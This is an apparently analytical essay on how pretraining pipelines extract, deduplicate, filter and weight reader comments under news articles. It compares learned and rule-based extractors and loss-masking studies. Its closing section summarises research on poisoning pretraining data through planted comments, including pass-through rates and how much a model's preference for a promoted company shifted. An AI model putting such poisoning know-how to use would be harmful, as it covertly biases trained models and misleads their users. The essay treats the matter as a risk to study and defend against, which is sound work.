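Benchmarks of this kind measure how well a tool's output matches human markings. Li and colleagues tested how models perform after training on the output, which matters more to a model developer. They extracted text from the raw pages behind DCLM with Resiliparse 0.14.5, Trafilatura 2.0.0 and jusText 3.0.2. They then applied DCLM's filtering and deduplication to each tool's output and trained models on the results.

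Models trained on text from the different extractors scored about the same on a standard set of language tasks. With 7 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, the scores were 42.6 for Resiliparse, 41.9 for Trafilatura and 41.2 for jusText. These differences may be noise. When the researchers trained smaller models three times each, the average scores were 28.3 for Resiliparse and 28.6 for Trafilatura, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0.

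The extractors differed much more in which pages survived the filter. Of the pages that passed in at least one version, 61% passed in only one. The extracted text affects a page's filter score, so a page can pass with one extractor and fail with another. The researchers took the union of the three sets, keeping one version of each page. With the same filter threshold for each extractor, the union had 47% more tokens than Resiliparse alone in the 138-billion-token experiment. In a larger experiment, with a looser threshold for Trafilatura and jusText, it had 71% more (662 billion tokens against 386 billion), and the benchmark score stayed about the same (47.6 against 47.4). A second round of deduplication removed 7 to 8% of the tokens from the unions tested, and the researchers reported a remaining gain of up to 58%.

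Li and colleagues didn't measure comment text, so its share in the union is unknown. Their settings suggest that it differed between the versions. They ran Trafilatura with its default arguments, which should have kept any thread it recognised, while jusText judged comments by the same tests as other blocks. Suppose that Trafilatura returns all 2,600 words of the city-budget page and Resiliparse returns only the 600-word report. There are three ways for the page to enter the union:

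- If only the long version passes the filter, the union gains a page that is 77% comments.
- If only the short version passes, it gains the report alone.
- If both pass, a selection rule decides. One of the researchers' rules picks a version at random, and the other prefers Resiliparse's, then Trafilatura's, then jusText's.

The filter therefore strongly influences the outcome. Wettig and colleagues found that DCLM's filter raises the share of comment sections and lowers the share of news. If it also favours news articles with a thread attached, a union would tend to add the versions that include comments. A filter for educational text might instead admit the same articles only without their comments. Either way, a developer who excludes comments in one extractor can bring them back by adding another with different settings.

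A union may also make repeated articles harder to detect. Li and colleagues identify a page by its record number and capture date, so two captures of the budget page count as different pages. If one enters the union with its comments and the other without, they share 600 of 2,600 words, or 23%. Deduplication based on high overlap between whole documents would probably keep both, and the model would train on the article twice. If both captures entered without comments, they would be identical and easy to match.

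The similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that comments don't matter, because the same tests missed a large difference in how the extractors handle tables. When Li and colleagues added pages with data tables to the training mix, models scored 11.9 on questions about tables if Resiliparse had extracted those pages, 3.7 with Trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText, which generally removes tables. General benchmarks could also miss an effect of comments on source attribution.

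A hand-marked sample of news pages can also measure the comment share of a union. Auditors run each extractor and the filter on the sample, apply the selection rule, and count the marked comment words that remain. They should do this for each extractor's output as well as the union, since one tool can supply nearly all the comments even when the average is low.

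## Separating articles from comments with learned models

Rule-based extractors often recognise a comment thread only if a web developer has given its container an obvious name. A trained model can also use the words on the page, so in principle it can find a thread inside a container named "reader-voices". Dripper, FinerWeb-10BT and ReScraper all apply trained models to web text for pretraining. All three are designed to remove clutter, and none has a separate label for reader comments. They can affect whether a comment stays in the document, but they don't record where the article ends.

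### Labelling blocks

*Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) treats extraction as a labelling task. A program splits a page's HTML into blocks, roughly wherever a browser would start a new line. It removes scripts, headers, footers, asides, and nearly all attributes except class and id, which shortens the average page from 44,591 tokens to 6,961. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters then labels each numbered block "main" or "other", and the program assembles the main blocks into a document. The software restricts the model's output to these labels, so the model can't add text that wasn't on the page.

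Suppose block 31 of the city-budget page is the last paragraph of the report, block 32 is a username and block 33 is that reader's comment. If Dripper keeps the comment, its output is:

```
{"31": "main", "32": "other", "33": "main"}
```

The comment then follows the report directly, without the name that separated them on the page. This is intended. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, labelled about 986,000 pages to train Dripper, with instructions to keep text written by users but exclude usernames and timestamps. The human annotators of WebMainBench, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, followed a similar rule. By that standard, a perfect extraction of the city-budget page contains the report and all 40 comments, but no usernames.

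Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, used Dripper, also called MinerU-HTML, to build a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens from two Common Crawl snapshots. Running the model on every page would have taken too much compute, so they grouped pages that share a site template, ran the model on one page from each group, and turned its labels into fixed rules for the rest. They estimate that Common Crawl's 300 billion pages form about 1.2 billion groups, so only 0.4% of pages need the model. Because the same rules apply across a group, one wrong decision about a newspaper's comment section can affect thousands of its articles.

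### Labelling lines

For *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents, whose text Trafilatura had already extracted. The model labeled up to 15 consecutive lines at a time and created 547 labels, adding one whenever it found a new kind of low-quality text. The researchers reduced these to eight categories, such as navigation, promotion and offensive content, and classed the remaining 86% of lines as clean. None of the eight categories covers reader comments, and the researchers' definition of high-quality text explicitly includes forum posts.

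They then trained a smaller classifier to score lines across 10 billion tokens, each without its surrounding text. The highest-scoring lines include a shopper's remark that begins "I loved the way this shirt looked", while copyright notices and lists of tags score lowest. The claim that the mayor's brother holds the road-repair contract would probably be scored as clean too, but a crude insult might not. The filter could therefore remove the abuse that makes a thread recognisable as a comment thread and leave its factual claims.

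Small GPT-2 models trained on the filtered text took about 32% fewer steps to match the best score that models trained on the unfiltered text reached on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. The researchers trained on each version of the data five times. The result supports removing clutter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing comments.

### Scores on pages with user text

Ma and colleagues report scores for conversational pages, which GPT-5 identified by their user-generated content. Liu and colleagues tested a newer version of Dripper and sorted the benchmark's pages by WebOrganizer format. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) compares 13 extractors on 1,497 pages of seven types, including articles and forums.

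| Pages and source | Dripper | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational, Ma and colleagues | 0.767 | 0.575 | 0.535 |
| Conversational, Liu and colleagues | 0.854 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| Comment Section, Liu and colleagues | 0.831 | 0.540 | 0.483 |
| News Article, Liu and colleagues | 0.957 | 0.833 | 0.768 |
| Forum, Foley | 0.794 | 0.575 | 0.758 |
| Article, Foley | 0.928 | 0.924 | 0.871 |

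All the scores are F1 values, but those in the first four rows measure overlap in five-word sequences, while Foley's scores measure matching words in any order. Scores are comparable only within a row.

Dripper's advantage over Trafilatura is much larger on discussions than on articles. On Liu and colleagues' Comment Section pages, a program that keeps all the text on the page scored 0.601, higher than every rule-based extractor. Foley attributes low forum scores to tools that treat elements with comment-related class names as boilerplate. Removing those elements strips a forum page of its main content, but it is useful on a news page if the developer wants to drop the comment thread.

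The scores don't establish how well Dripper handles comments under news articles. WebMainBench counts user comments as main content, so a tool loses points for removing them even if the person using it wanted them removed. The conversational category also groups forums with any other page that contains user-written text.

Ma and colleagues also tested how the choice of extractor affects trained models. They extracted the same two snapshots with Dripper and with Trafilatura, applied the same filters, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens from each extractor's output. Average accuracy on 13 benchmarks was 50.82% with Dripper and 49.74% with Trafilatura. The gap varied during training, and at 54.5 billion tokens the Trafilatura model was slightly ahead (49.65% against 49.61%).

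Dripper's documents were 16% longer on average. Some of the extra text may be comments, but Dripper also preserves more code, formulas and tables, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### Extracting, editing and rewriting with one model

*ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces both the extractor and the filters that usually follow it with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The model's input is all the visible text of a page, with each line numbered. It always extracts first, then chooses one of four other operations.

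| Operation | Effect | Possible use on a news page |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Removes lines outside the main content | Menus and footer |
| Keep | Leaves the extracted text unchanged | A clean report |
| Edit | Removes further lines or parts of lines | "Comments are closed" |
| Delete | Discards the page | A login page |
| Rewrite | Replaces the text with a paraphrase | A short notice buried in advertising |

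Apart from a rewrite, the output is only a list of removals, such as "rm 15-18" for lines 15 to 18.

ReScraper learned these operations from three other models. Dripper supplied the extraction labels, and Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose language model, decided what to keep, edit or delete. The third model, RePro, paraphrased pages that Qwen rejected but that scored at least 1 out of 5 for educational value on the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

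The researchers applied ReScraper to 18 million pages and trained models of three sizes on the result. They evaluated the models with the DCLM Core score, an average over 22 tasks where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect performance.

| Model size | ReScraper | Best alternative | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.153 | 0.147 | 4.7% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.273 | 0.262 | 4.6% |
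| 2.8 billion | 0.318 | 0.307 | 3.8% |

The differences are small in absolute terms. At the smallest size, ReScraper led by 0.007, and its score had a standard deviation of 0.004 over five training runs. The researchers didn't repeat the runs for the two larger sizes.

ReScraper needed 494 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips to process the 18 million pages, or about 10 pages per second on each chip. Dripper needed 1,366 hours for the same pages. Common Crawl's October 2026 archive is 120 times as large, so at these rates ReScraper would need about 59,000 hours and Dripper 164,000. Rule-based tools need far less computing. Foley measured 0.028 seconds per page for Resiliparse and 0.097 for Trafilatura on an ordinary processor, against 1.57 for Dripper on a data-centre chip. A developer concerned only with news comments could run a learned model on known publishers' pages and use rules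 for everything else.

### How ReScraper might treat a news page

ReScraper's extraction step imitates Dripper, so its handling of the comments on the city-budget page depends first on whether Dripper would label them "main". Dripper's training instructions include user-generated text in "main", but they also make relevance to the page's core theme the primary test and default to "other" in doubtful cases. ReScraper might therefore keep a comment about the road budget and drop an unrelated one.

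The next step is unlikely to remove the comments that remain. The refining prompt that Yu and colleagues gave Qwen lists menus, like counts and the notice "Comments are closed" as noise, but not reader comments. The 600-word report should also be enough to keep the page from being deleted. ReScraper could plausibly output the report with none, some or all of the 40 comments.

The published evaluation doesn't show which of these is typical. The researchers had another language model score ReScraper's and Dripper's extractions. They told it to count comments as main content on forums and question-and-answer pages, but to treat them as optional on articles and blog posts. Keeping or dropping the city-budget thread would therefore not change the score. A developer who cares about such threads has to run ReScraper on saved news pages and count the comments that remain.

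A very long comment thread can also make an extractor drop the article. Yu and colleagues' ReScraper skips any page whose prompt exceeds 29,696 tokens. A typical Guardian thread in Alshehri and colleagues' data has 270 comments of 54 words, or about 19,000 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word, before counting usernames, buttons and line numbers. A thread twice as long would exceed the limit. Dripper has a similar limit, but one version uses Trafilatura for longer pages.

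Changing how ReScraper treats comments would require adding a rule to the prompts, relabelling the training pages and retraining the model. The original labelling and training took about 640 chip-hours, only slightly more than one run over the 18 million pages takes.

### Whether rewriting erases who said what

Some information about speakers is lost before any rewriting. Dripper's instructions classify usernames, and usually an article's author, as "other". The refining prompt instructs Qwen to keep bylines, but Qwen received only the text Dripper kept. A finished document may therefore name neither the reporter nor the commenters.

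Rewriting may add to this loss, though how much is conjecture. RePro's prompt specifies a paraphrase in "high-quality and clear English" and contains no instruction to preserve who said what. Suppose a reader writes "mayors brother got the roads contract, everyone knows it", and the paraphrase reads "The mayor's brother holds the road-repair contract." The paraphrase keeps most of the content but loses the careless style, which may be a language model's main clue for distinguishing a reader from a reporter.

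RePro could make the problem worse on long pages because it split them into pieces of 7,000 characters. At six characters per word, counting spaces, the first piece of the city-budget page would contain the whole report and about 11 comments. The second would contain only comments, which RePro would have to paraphrase without the article.

Yu and colleagues compared the rewritten pages with their sources using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The average score was 0.89, which suggests that the paraphrases stay close to the original content. But a paraphrase could score well while dropping the few words that credit a claim to a reader, so the result is weak evidence that the paraphrases preserve attribution.

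The risk is probably small for ordinary news pages, because ReScraper rewrites only pages that it would otherwise delete. Disabling rewriting shrank the corpus from 7.44 to 6.62 billion tokens, so rewritten text makes up about 11% of the full corpus. The risk matters more to a developer who paraphrases every page.

Researchers could easily test this by preparing 200 mixed pages with hand-marked segments, each with and without speaker labels, and having RePro paraphrase both versions. Annotators would check a sample of claims in all four texts and record whom each text credits. Comparing the texts before and after paraphrasing would show how much of the confusion over who said what comes from rewriting, and how much was already there because the names were missing.

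### Splitting a page into two documents

It is safer to separate the article from the thread while the HTML still shows who wrote what. The procedure proposed below combines Dripper's blocks with ReScraper's numbered lines. Neither team has tested it.

1. Start from the archived HTML. Number every visible block and store its class, id and position.
2. Label each block as article, comment, speaker information or other. A hand-written rule can cover each common comment system. For other sites, train a classifier in the same way as Dripper but with these four labels.
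3. Write the article document from the headline, byline, date and article blocks, in their original order.
4. Write the thread document. Begin with the article's headline and address, then give each comment a number, a speaker and the number of the comment it answers.
5. Give both documents the same page identifier and capture date.
6. Check that every article and comment block appears in exactly one document, and compare the number of comments with any total displayed on the page. Have a person inspect the pages that fail.

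Part of the city-budget thread might then look like this:

| Comment | Speaker | Answers | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader 1 | the article | The mayor's brother holds the road-repair contract. |
| 2 | Reader 2 | the article | Councillor Hale wants to close two libraries. |
| 3 | Reader 3 | comment 2 | He voted against it last time. |

Numbering the readers hides their usernames but still shows when the same person comments twice. The "Answers" column shows that comment 3 is about Councillor Hale, not the mayor's brother. HTML often preserves this information by nesting replies inside the comment they answer. If a site displays replies in a flat list, "Answers" should be left empty rather than filled with a guess by the splitter.

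When articles and comments are split, a model can no longer use the full article to predict the comments, many of which make little sense without it. Repeating the article's opening paragraph at the top of the thread would restore some context. None of the studies above compares models trained on joined and split pages, so how much the missing context matters is unknown.

The shared identifier lets a developer later delete the thread, reduce its weight or rejoin it to the article with source labels, without repeating the extraction.

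### Hard cases

Reporters and readers sometimes quote each other. If a reader copies a sentence from the article to dispute it, the sentence belongs in the thread document, marked as a quotation so that the reporter's claim doesn't look like the reader's own. Searching each comment for long word sequences from the article will find most of these quotations, and the same method can find replies that quote earlier comments. When a reporter quotes a reader, the quotation stays in the article with its attribution.

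Live blogs resemble comment threads because they consist of many short entries with names and times. A splitter that relies on this pattern could put a newsroom's entire coverage of a council meeting in the thread document. Bylines and staff badges are better evidence than layout that an entry is from the newsroom. The times should stay in the text, despite Dripper's rule against timestamps, because many live blogs put the newest entry first and the times show the order in which events happened.

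Readers write letters to the editor, but an editor selects them and may shorten or correct them. Letters need their own label because including them in the article document would present opinions as reporting, and including them in the comment thread would group them with text that nobody checked. Each letter should keep its signature.

An embedded social media post belongs in the article document, with the name of the account that posted it, because the reporter chose to include it even though someone else wrote it. If the site loads the post with a script, the post may be missing from the archived article while the sentence introducing it remains. The splitter should mark the gap so that the next paragraph doesn't look like the missing quotation.

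### Scoring the boundary

To evaluate a splitter, a person marks the true boundary between article and comments on a sample of pages, and a program counts how many characters the splitter put in the right document. Characters are a better unit than blocks because a block can be a single word or a 2,000-word article, as Liu and colleagues note. The count should use each character's position on the page. Foley's measure ignores word order, so it could credit the splitter for a word from the article when the extracted copy came from a comment.

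At six characters per word, the city-budget report has 3,600 characters and the thread has 12,000. If the splitter puts the boundary 600 characters too late, the first two comments end up in the article document, which then has 4,200 characters. The table compares this with other mistakes.

| Result | Article precision | Article recall | Thread recall | All characters correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
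| First two comments in the article | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 96% |
| Last 600 characters of the report in the thread | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 96% |
| Whole page in the article | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 23% |
| Whole page in the thread | undefined | 0.00 | 1.00 | 77% |

Overall accuracy is misleading. A program that labels all the text as comments gets 77% of the characters right without finding any boundary. The mistakes in the first two rows result in the same accuracy, but the first puts the unsupported claim about the mayor's brother into the newspaper's report, while the second leaves the report incomplete.

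For source attribution, the most useful number is the share of the article document that readers wrote. It is 600/4,200, or 14%, in the first row and zero in the second. An evaluation should also report how many pages have any comment text in the article document, because an average over thousands of clean pages can hide a few newspapers where the splitter always fails.

### The effect on deduplication

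How easily comments hide a repeated article depends on the deduplication method. The usual one, MinHash, breaks each document into short overlapping word sequences, often five words long. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets,

J = (sequences in both documents) / (sequences in either document).

Suppose two crawls of the city-budget page contain the same 600-word report but entirely different 2,000-word threads. They share 600 of 4,600 words, or 13%, and 596 of 4,596 five-word sequences, also 13%. Threads can differ entirely when a site displays only its newest comments, or when two newspapers publish the same news-agency report.

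MinHash estimates J without comparing the full sets. A hash function turns every sequence into an effectively random number, and the program stores the smallest number for each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their sequences. The two stored numbers match if that sequence is in both documents, which happens with probability J. The share of matches across many hash functions is therefore an estimate of J.

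*The FineWeb Datasets* describes a typical configuration, which aims to catch documents that are at least 75% similar. It uses 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴.

| Two copies of the city-budget page | J | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 40 comments each, all different | 13% | about 1 in a million |
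| One copy with 40 comments, one with none | 23% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 10 comments, then the same 10 plus 30 more | 42% | 1.4% |
| 30 comments, then the same 30 plus 10 more | 81% | 94% |
| The report alone in both copies | 100% | 100% |

Very little comment text is enough to hide a duplicate. If each copy has two 50-word comments that the other lacks, similarity falls to 600/800, or 75%. FineWeb's developers deduplicated each crawl separately, so copies from different months would survive in FineWeb whatever their comments. The calculation applies to copies within one crawl, such as news-agency reports, and to developers who deduplicate across crawls.

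Yu and colleagues instead used the Bloom filter from *DataComp-LM*, with 13-word sequences and a threshold of 0.8. A Bloom filter is a compact record of the sequences in all the text processed so far. Only about 23% of the second copy's sequences would already be in the record, so the whole document would pass. But the DataComp-LM version also checks individual paragraphs, and every paragraph of the repeated report would exceed the threshold. The filter could delete the report from the second copy and leave 2,000 words of comments with no article.

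Splitting the pages before deduplication avoids both problems. The two article documents are identical, so even an exact comparison finds them, and threads with different comments remain separate documents. Splitting doesn't remove the comments repeated when a thread grows between crawls. If the first crawl caught 10 comments and the second caught the same 10 plus 30 more, the thread documents are only about 25% similar, and MinHash would probably keep both. Keeping only the latest capture of each page address removes this repetition and usually leaves out comments that moderators deleted between the two crawls.

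## Choosing whether to delete, keep or down-weight comments

The main options for a developer who has separated a comment thread from its article are to delete the thread, keep it as its own document, keep it as context without training the model to predict it, or include it in training less often. No known experiment compares these options on news comments, so the evidence for each comes from experiments with forums, toxic text and medical text.

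The table shows how many words of the city-budget page the model would learn to predict under each choice.

| Treatment of the thread | Article words | Comment words | Comment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined to the article | 600 | 2,000 | 77% |
| Deleted | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| Separate document | 600 | 2,000 | 77% |
| Context only | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| Included one time in ten | 600 | 200 on average | 25% |

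Splitting the page leaves the share at 77%, because the model still trains on every word. It changes only the context, so the comments no longer look like a continuation of the newspaper's report.

If a thread enters training with probability w, the expected comment share is

2,000w / (600 + 2,000w).

To cut the comments' share of the text from 77% to 10%, the developer would have to separate the threads from the articles and then include only about one thread in 30. Keeping one whole page in ten would discard nine tenths of the reporting and leave the comments' share at 77%.

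Keeping the thread as context relies on loss masking. The model reads the masked tokens, but the loss excludes them, so the model isn't trained to predict them. They affect training only by helping the model predict later, unmasked tokens. On the city-budget page the thread comes last, so masking all 40 comments has the same effect as deleting them, except that the computer has to process 2,600 words instead of 600.

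The developer could put the comment thread before the article, but the model would then learn to write news reports from readers' reactions, including the claim about the mayor's brother. Masking some comments and training on the replies to them makes more sense.

### Whether a separate thread can still use the article

Developers train on sequences of a fixed length and usually pack several documents into each one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example that uses sequences of about 16,000 tokens. The training program marks where each document starts and blocks attention between documents, so the model cannot use tokens from one document to predict tokens in another. If a comment thread is a separate document, the model predicts it without the article's text, except for any headline or opening paragraph that the developer copied into the thread.

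Packing can also bring related documents together. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) describes a method that fills a sequence with similar documents retrieved from the corpus. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that blocking attention between documents usually improved a model's predictions, but related documents could benefit from a shared context. The benefit was large on MultiNews, whose documents are more closely related, but only when the model trained on the data more than once.

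An article and its thread are also closely related. A developer could place them side by side as two documents, with a boundary marker between them, and let the model attend across it. The model could then use the article to interpret the comments, and the marker would show where the article ends. The experiments measured how well models predict text, so they don't establish whether this arrangement would prevent misattribution.

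### What the register experiments found

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, tested which kinds of web text (registers) make good training data. They trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens each, using English documents from HPLT v2 with register labels. They averaged each model's accuracy across nine benchmarks, which include tests of science knowledge, sentence completion and common sense.

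| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| News only | 41.8% |
| Interactive Discussion only | 43.1% |
| Narrative only, including news and blogs | 44.1% |
| Opinion only | 44.7% |
| Unfiltered HPLT v2 | 45.7% |
| Mixture of instructions and descriptions | 46.6% |
| The same mixture with Opinion | 47.5% |
| With Opinion and Narrative | 47.2% |
| With Opinion, Narrative and Interactive Discussion | 46.4% |

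A model trained only on news did worse than one trained only on discussion. Adding opinion text to an already strong mixture raised the score by almost a point, and adding discussion later lowered it by about as much.

The drop doesn't establish that discussion is harmful. Every mixture had the same total size, divided equally among its parts, so adding discussion cut each of the other five parts from 20 billion tokens to about 16.7 billion. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have done worse because it was trained on discussion or because it was trained on less of everything else. Adding opinion raised the score even though it also displaced other text, so the evidence for opinion is stronger than the evidence against discussion. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so the amount of random variation is unknown.

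The experiments also provide little evidence about newspaper comment threads. Because HPLT v2 leaves comments out, most of its news pages have probably lost their threads, and its discussion data probably comes mostly from forums.

Benchmark accuracy is a poor measure of the harm that comments might cause. Myntti and colleagues point out that a model trained on song lyrics will score badly because none of the benchmarks tests poetry. None of them tests source attribution or bias either, so a model could have serious problems with both and still answer every science question correctly.

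The same problem affects developers who use benchmarks to decide how often to sample each kind of text. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of formats and used the results to predict the best proportions, which depended on the target benchmark.

| Format | Original share | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
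| News Article | 9.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |

MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and HellaSwag tests sentence completion. A developer who optimised for both would cut news reports by two thirds but comment sections by only a quarter, which would be a strange choice for a model that has to answer questions about the news. The researchers also warn that the predictions are sensitive to noise and may not hold for larger models.

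### Removing toxic text

Abuse is one of the main reasons to delete comments, and researchers have studied removing toxic text more thoroughly than removing comments. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran some of the early large experiments, training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. To filter for toxicity, they removed documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments.

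Stricter toxicity filters made the models produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it. They also hurt unrelated skills. The strictest filter kept 61% of the C4 dataset and lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller dataset may explain this drop. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of documents raised performance by 1.7%.

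These filters score whole documents, so they work poorly on pages that combine an article with comments. A few abusive comments could push the city-budget page over the threshold, which would remove the report as well as the comments. The neutral report could also lower the page's score enough for the abuse to stay. Splitting the page first lets the developer filter only the thread.

Longpre and colleagues also removed social sources from another dataset, the Pile. Average scores for question answering, toxicity recognition and toxic output all changed by 0.4 or less. This is weak evidence that discussion is unimportant, because those sources made up only about 1% of the data.

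In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that some toxic text can make a model easier to correct later. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, increasing the share of these posts in steps up to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the toxic posts didn't displace clean text. They then tried several ways of reducing toxic output and scored the results on two sets of prompts from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

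| Correction | ToxiGen, clean data → 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data → 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 |
| Polite instruction in the prompt | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 → 37.6 | 28.0 → 25.8 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 |

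Steering changes a model's internal activity as it generates text, here moving it away from a pattern associated with toxicity. Without correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean data alone. After any of the corrections, it was less toxic. Li and colleagues attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the 4chan model's internal activity than from the clean model's. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and toxicity rose again above that level. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

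The result supports keeping some abusive comments if the developer plans to correct the model afterwards, but it is a reason for caution if the developer plans to release the model straight after pretraining. The 10% figure is specific to small models and an extreme forum, and the researchers recommend finding the right amount by experiment. The benefit may also not extend to false claims. Toxic remarks have enough in common for a single correction to reduce many of them, but a polite rumour about a road contract may share nothing with the next rumour except being false.

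A developer could also rewrite abusive text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) does this to the training text, and a GPT-2 model trained on the rewritten text used toxic words much less often. Rewriting comments carries the same risk to source attribution as any other paraphrasing.

### Masking sentences and tokens

Loss masking can keep abusive comments in the training data without training a model to write them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested it on Reddit discussions in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on about 4 billion tokens, including 212 million from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They scored each sentence with a classifier and masked the loss on the 115 million tokens in sentences rated possibly or definitely toxic.

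The masked model recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on all the Reddit text, and it produced much less toxic text. Both advantages remained after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. Another model, trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences, didn't get better at recognising toxicity. Exposure to toxic language therefore seems to matter more than exposure to a forum's informal style.

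Masking suits threads in which readers answer one another. If the developer masks 10 of the 40 comments on the city budget, including the claim about the mayor's brother, the model predicts 1,500 words of comments and 600 words of reporting, so comments make up 71% of the words it predicts. If a later reader replies that the contract went to public tender, the model learns to produce that correction while reading the claim that prompted it. Masking such claims requires a classifier for unsupported claims, which is much harder to build than one for insults. Nobody has tested whether masking improves attribution.

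Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving related subjects such as biology. They compared three filtering methods. The first deleted whole documents, the second masked individual medical tokens, and the third also replaced those tokens with a placeholder so that the model couldn't read them.

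Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less harm to ability in biology. The advantage grew with model size. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens set medical learning back as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000. Deleting documents set it back only as much as cutting the computation by a factor of about 30.

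The case for filtering comments separately from articles is similar. Deleting the whole city-budget page to remove 2,000 words of comments also loses 600 words of reporting. Comments are easier to locate than medical tokens, so the developer may not need a classifier.

The experiment is less informative about abuse. Models trained on the token-filtered text could still learn to refuse medical questions, and replacing the tokens made this easier. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Toxic remarks mostly consist of ordinary words, so a model trained without such remarks may be worse at recognising them. That would explain why the toxicity filters in Longpre and colleagues' experiments made models worse at recognising toxicity.

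### What deletion loses

Deleting threads removes informal language, including dialects that rarely appear in edited news. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open pretraining corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent one such dialect, African American Language, and cites earlier evidence that C4's banned-word list removed a disproportionate amount of it. For *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but further reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

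These studies concern filters that select text by its content, whereas deleting every thread on news sites treats all commenters alike. But it also removes a source of text that people write in their own words. The loss is probably small in English, because forums and blogs supply plenty of informal text. It could be serious in a language whose speakers have few other places to write online.

Readers also correct articles. If the budget report gives the wrong date for the council's vote and a reader points this out, deleting the comments leaves only the error. Useful corrections are likely to be rare, since Alshehri and colleagues' figures suggest that only 1 to 6 of the 40 comments discuss the same matter as the article. The model also cannot reliably distinguish a real correction from a confident mistake.

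Threads also contain examples of disagreement. A news article about a city tax may quote one supporter and one opponent, while the thread shows how dozens of residents argue about it. A model trained only on the article may learn less about the range of people's beliefs and how they respond to each other. Forums contain similar arguments, but seldom about one city's budget.

### Privacy, abuse and planted comments

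Commenters may reveal where they live, who they work for or what illness they have, and few expect their comments to become training data. Abuse and personal information can also occur together. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in the Pile were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely as average to contain various kinds of personal information, but they found no such pattern in C4.

Masking usernames gives only limited protection. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The model used a name in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after normal training. But when a question supplied the name, the model answered 21% of the questions fully correctly, up from 3.5% before fine-tuning. Someone who knows a commenter's name might retrieve personal details in the same way. Replacing names with "Reader 1"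 and "Reader 2" before training is safer, though a detailed comment can still identify its writer.

An open comment section also lets strangers put text on a reputable newspaper's page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how much of this text could reach a training corpus. The researchers detected comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a late 2025 crawl. They replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages. The extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the later filters. Multiplying the three figures suggests that planted comments could reach the corpus through 0.13% of all pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus.

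The researchers also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Without the planted text, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted company in 52.5% of comparisons.

| Planted share of training tokens | After pretraining | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
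| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Reducing the planted text tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, barely changed its effect on the pretrained model. Even a hundredfold reduction left more than half of the effect. Sampling threads less often is therefore a weak defence against an organised campaign, although it reduces the amount of comment text. Training the model to follow instructions removed most of the effect at this size. The experiment didn't test whether planted text affects a model more when it appears under a news article.

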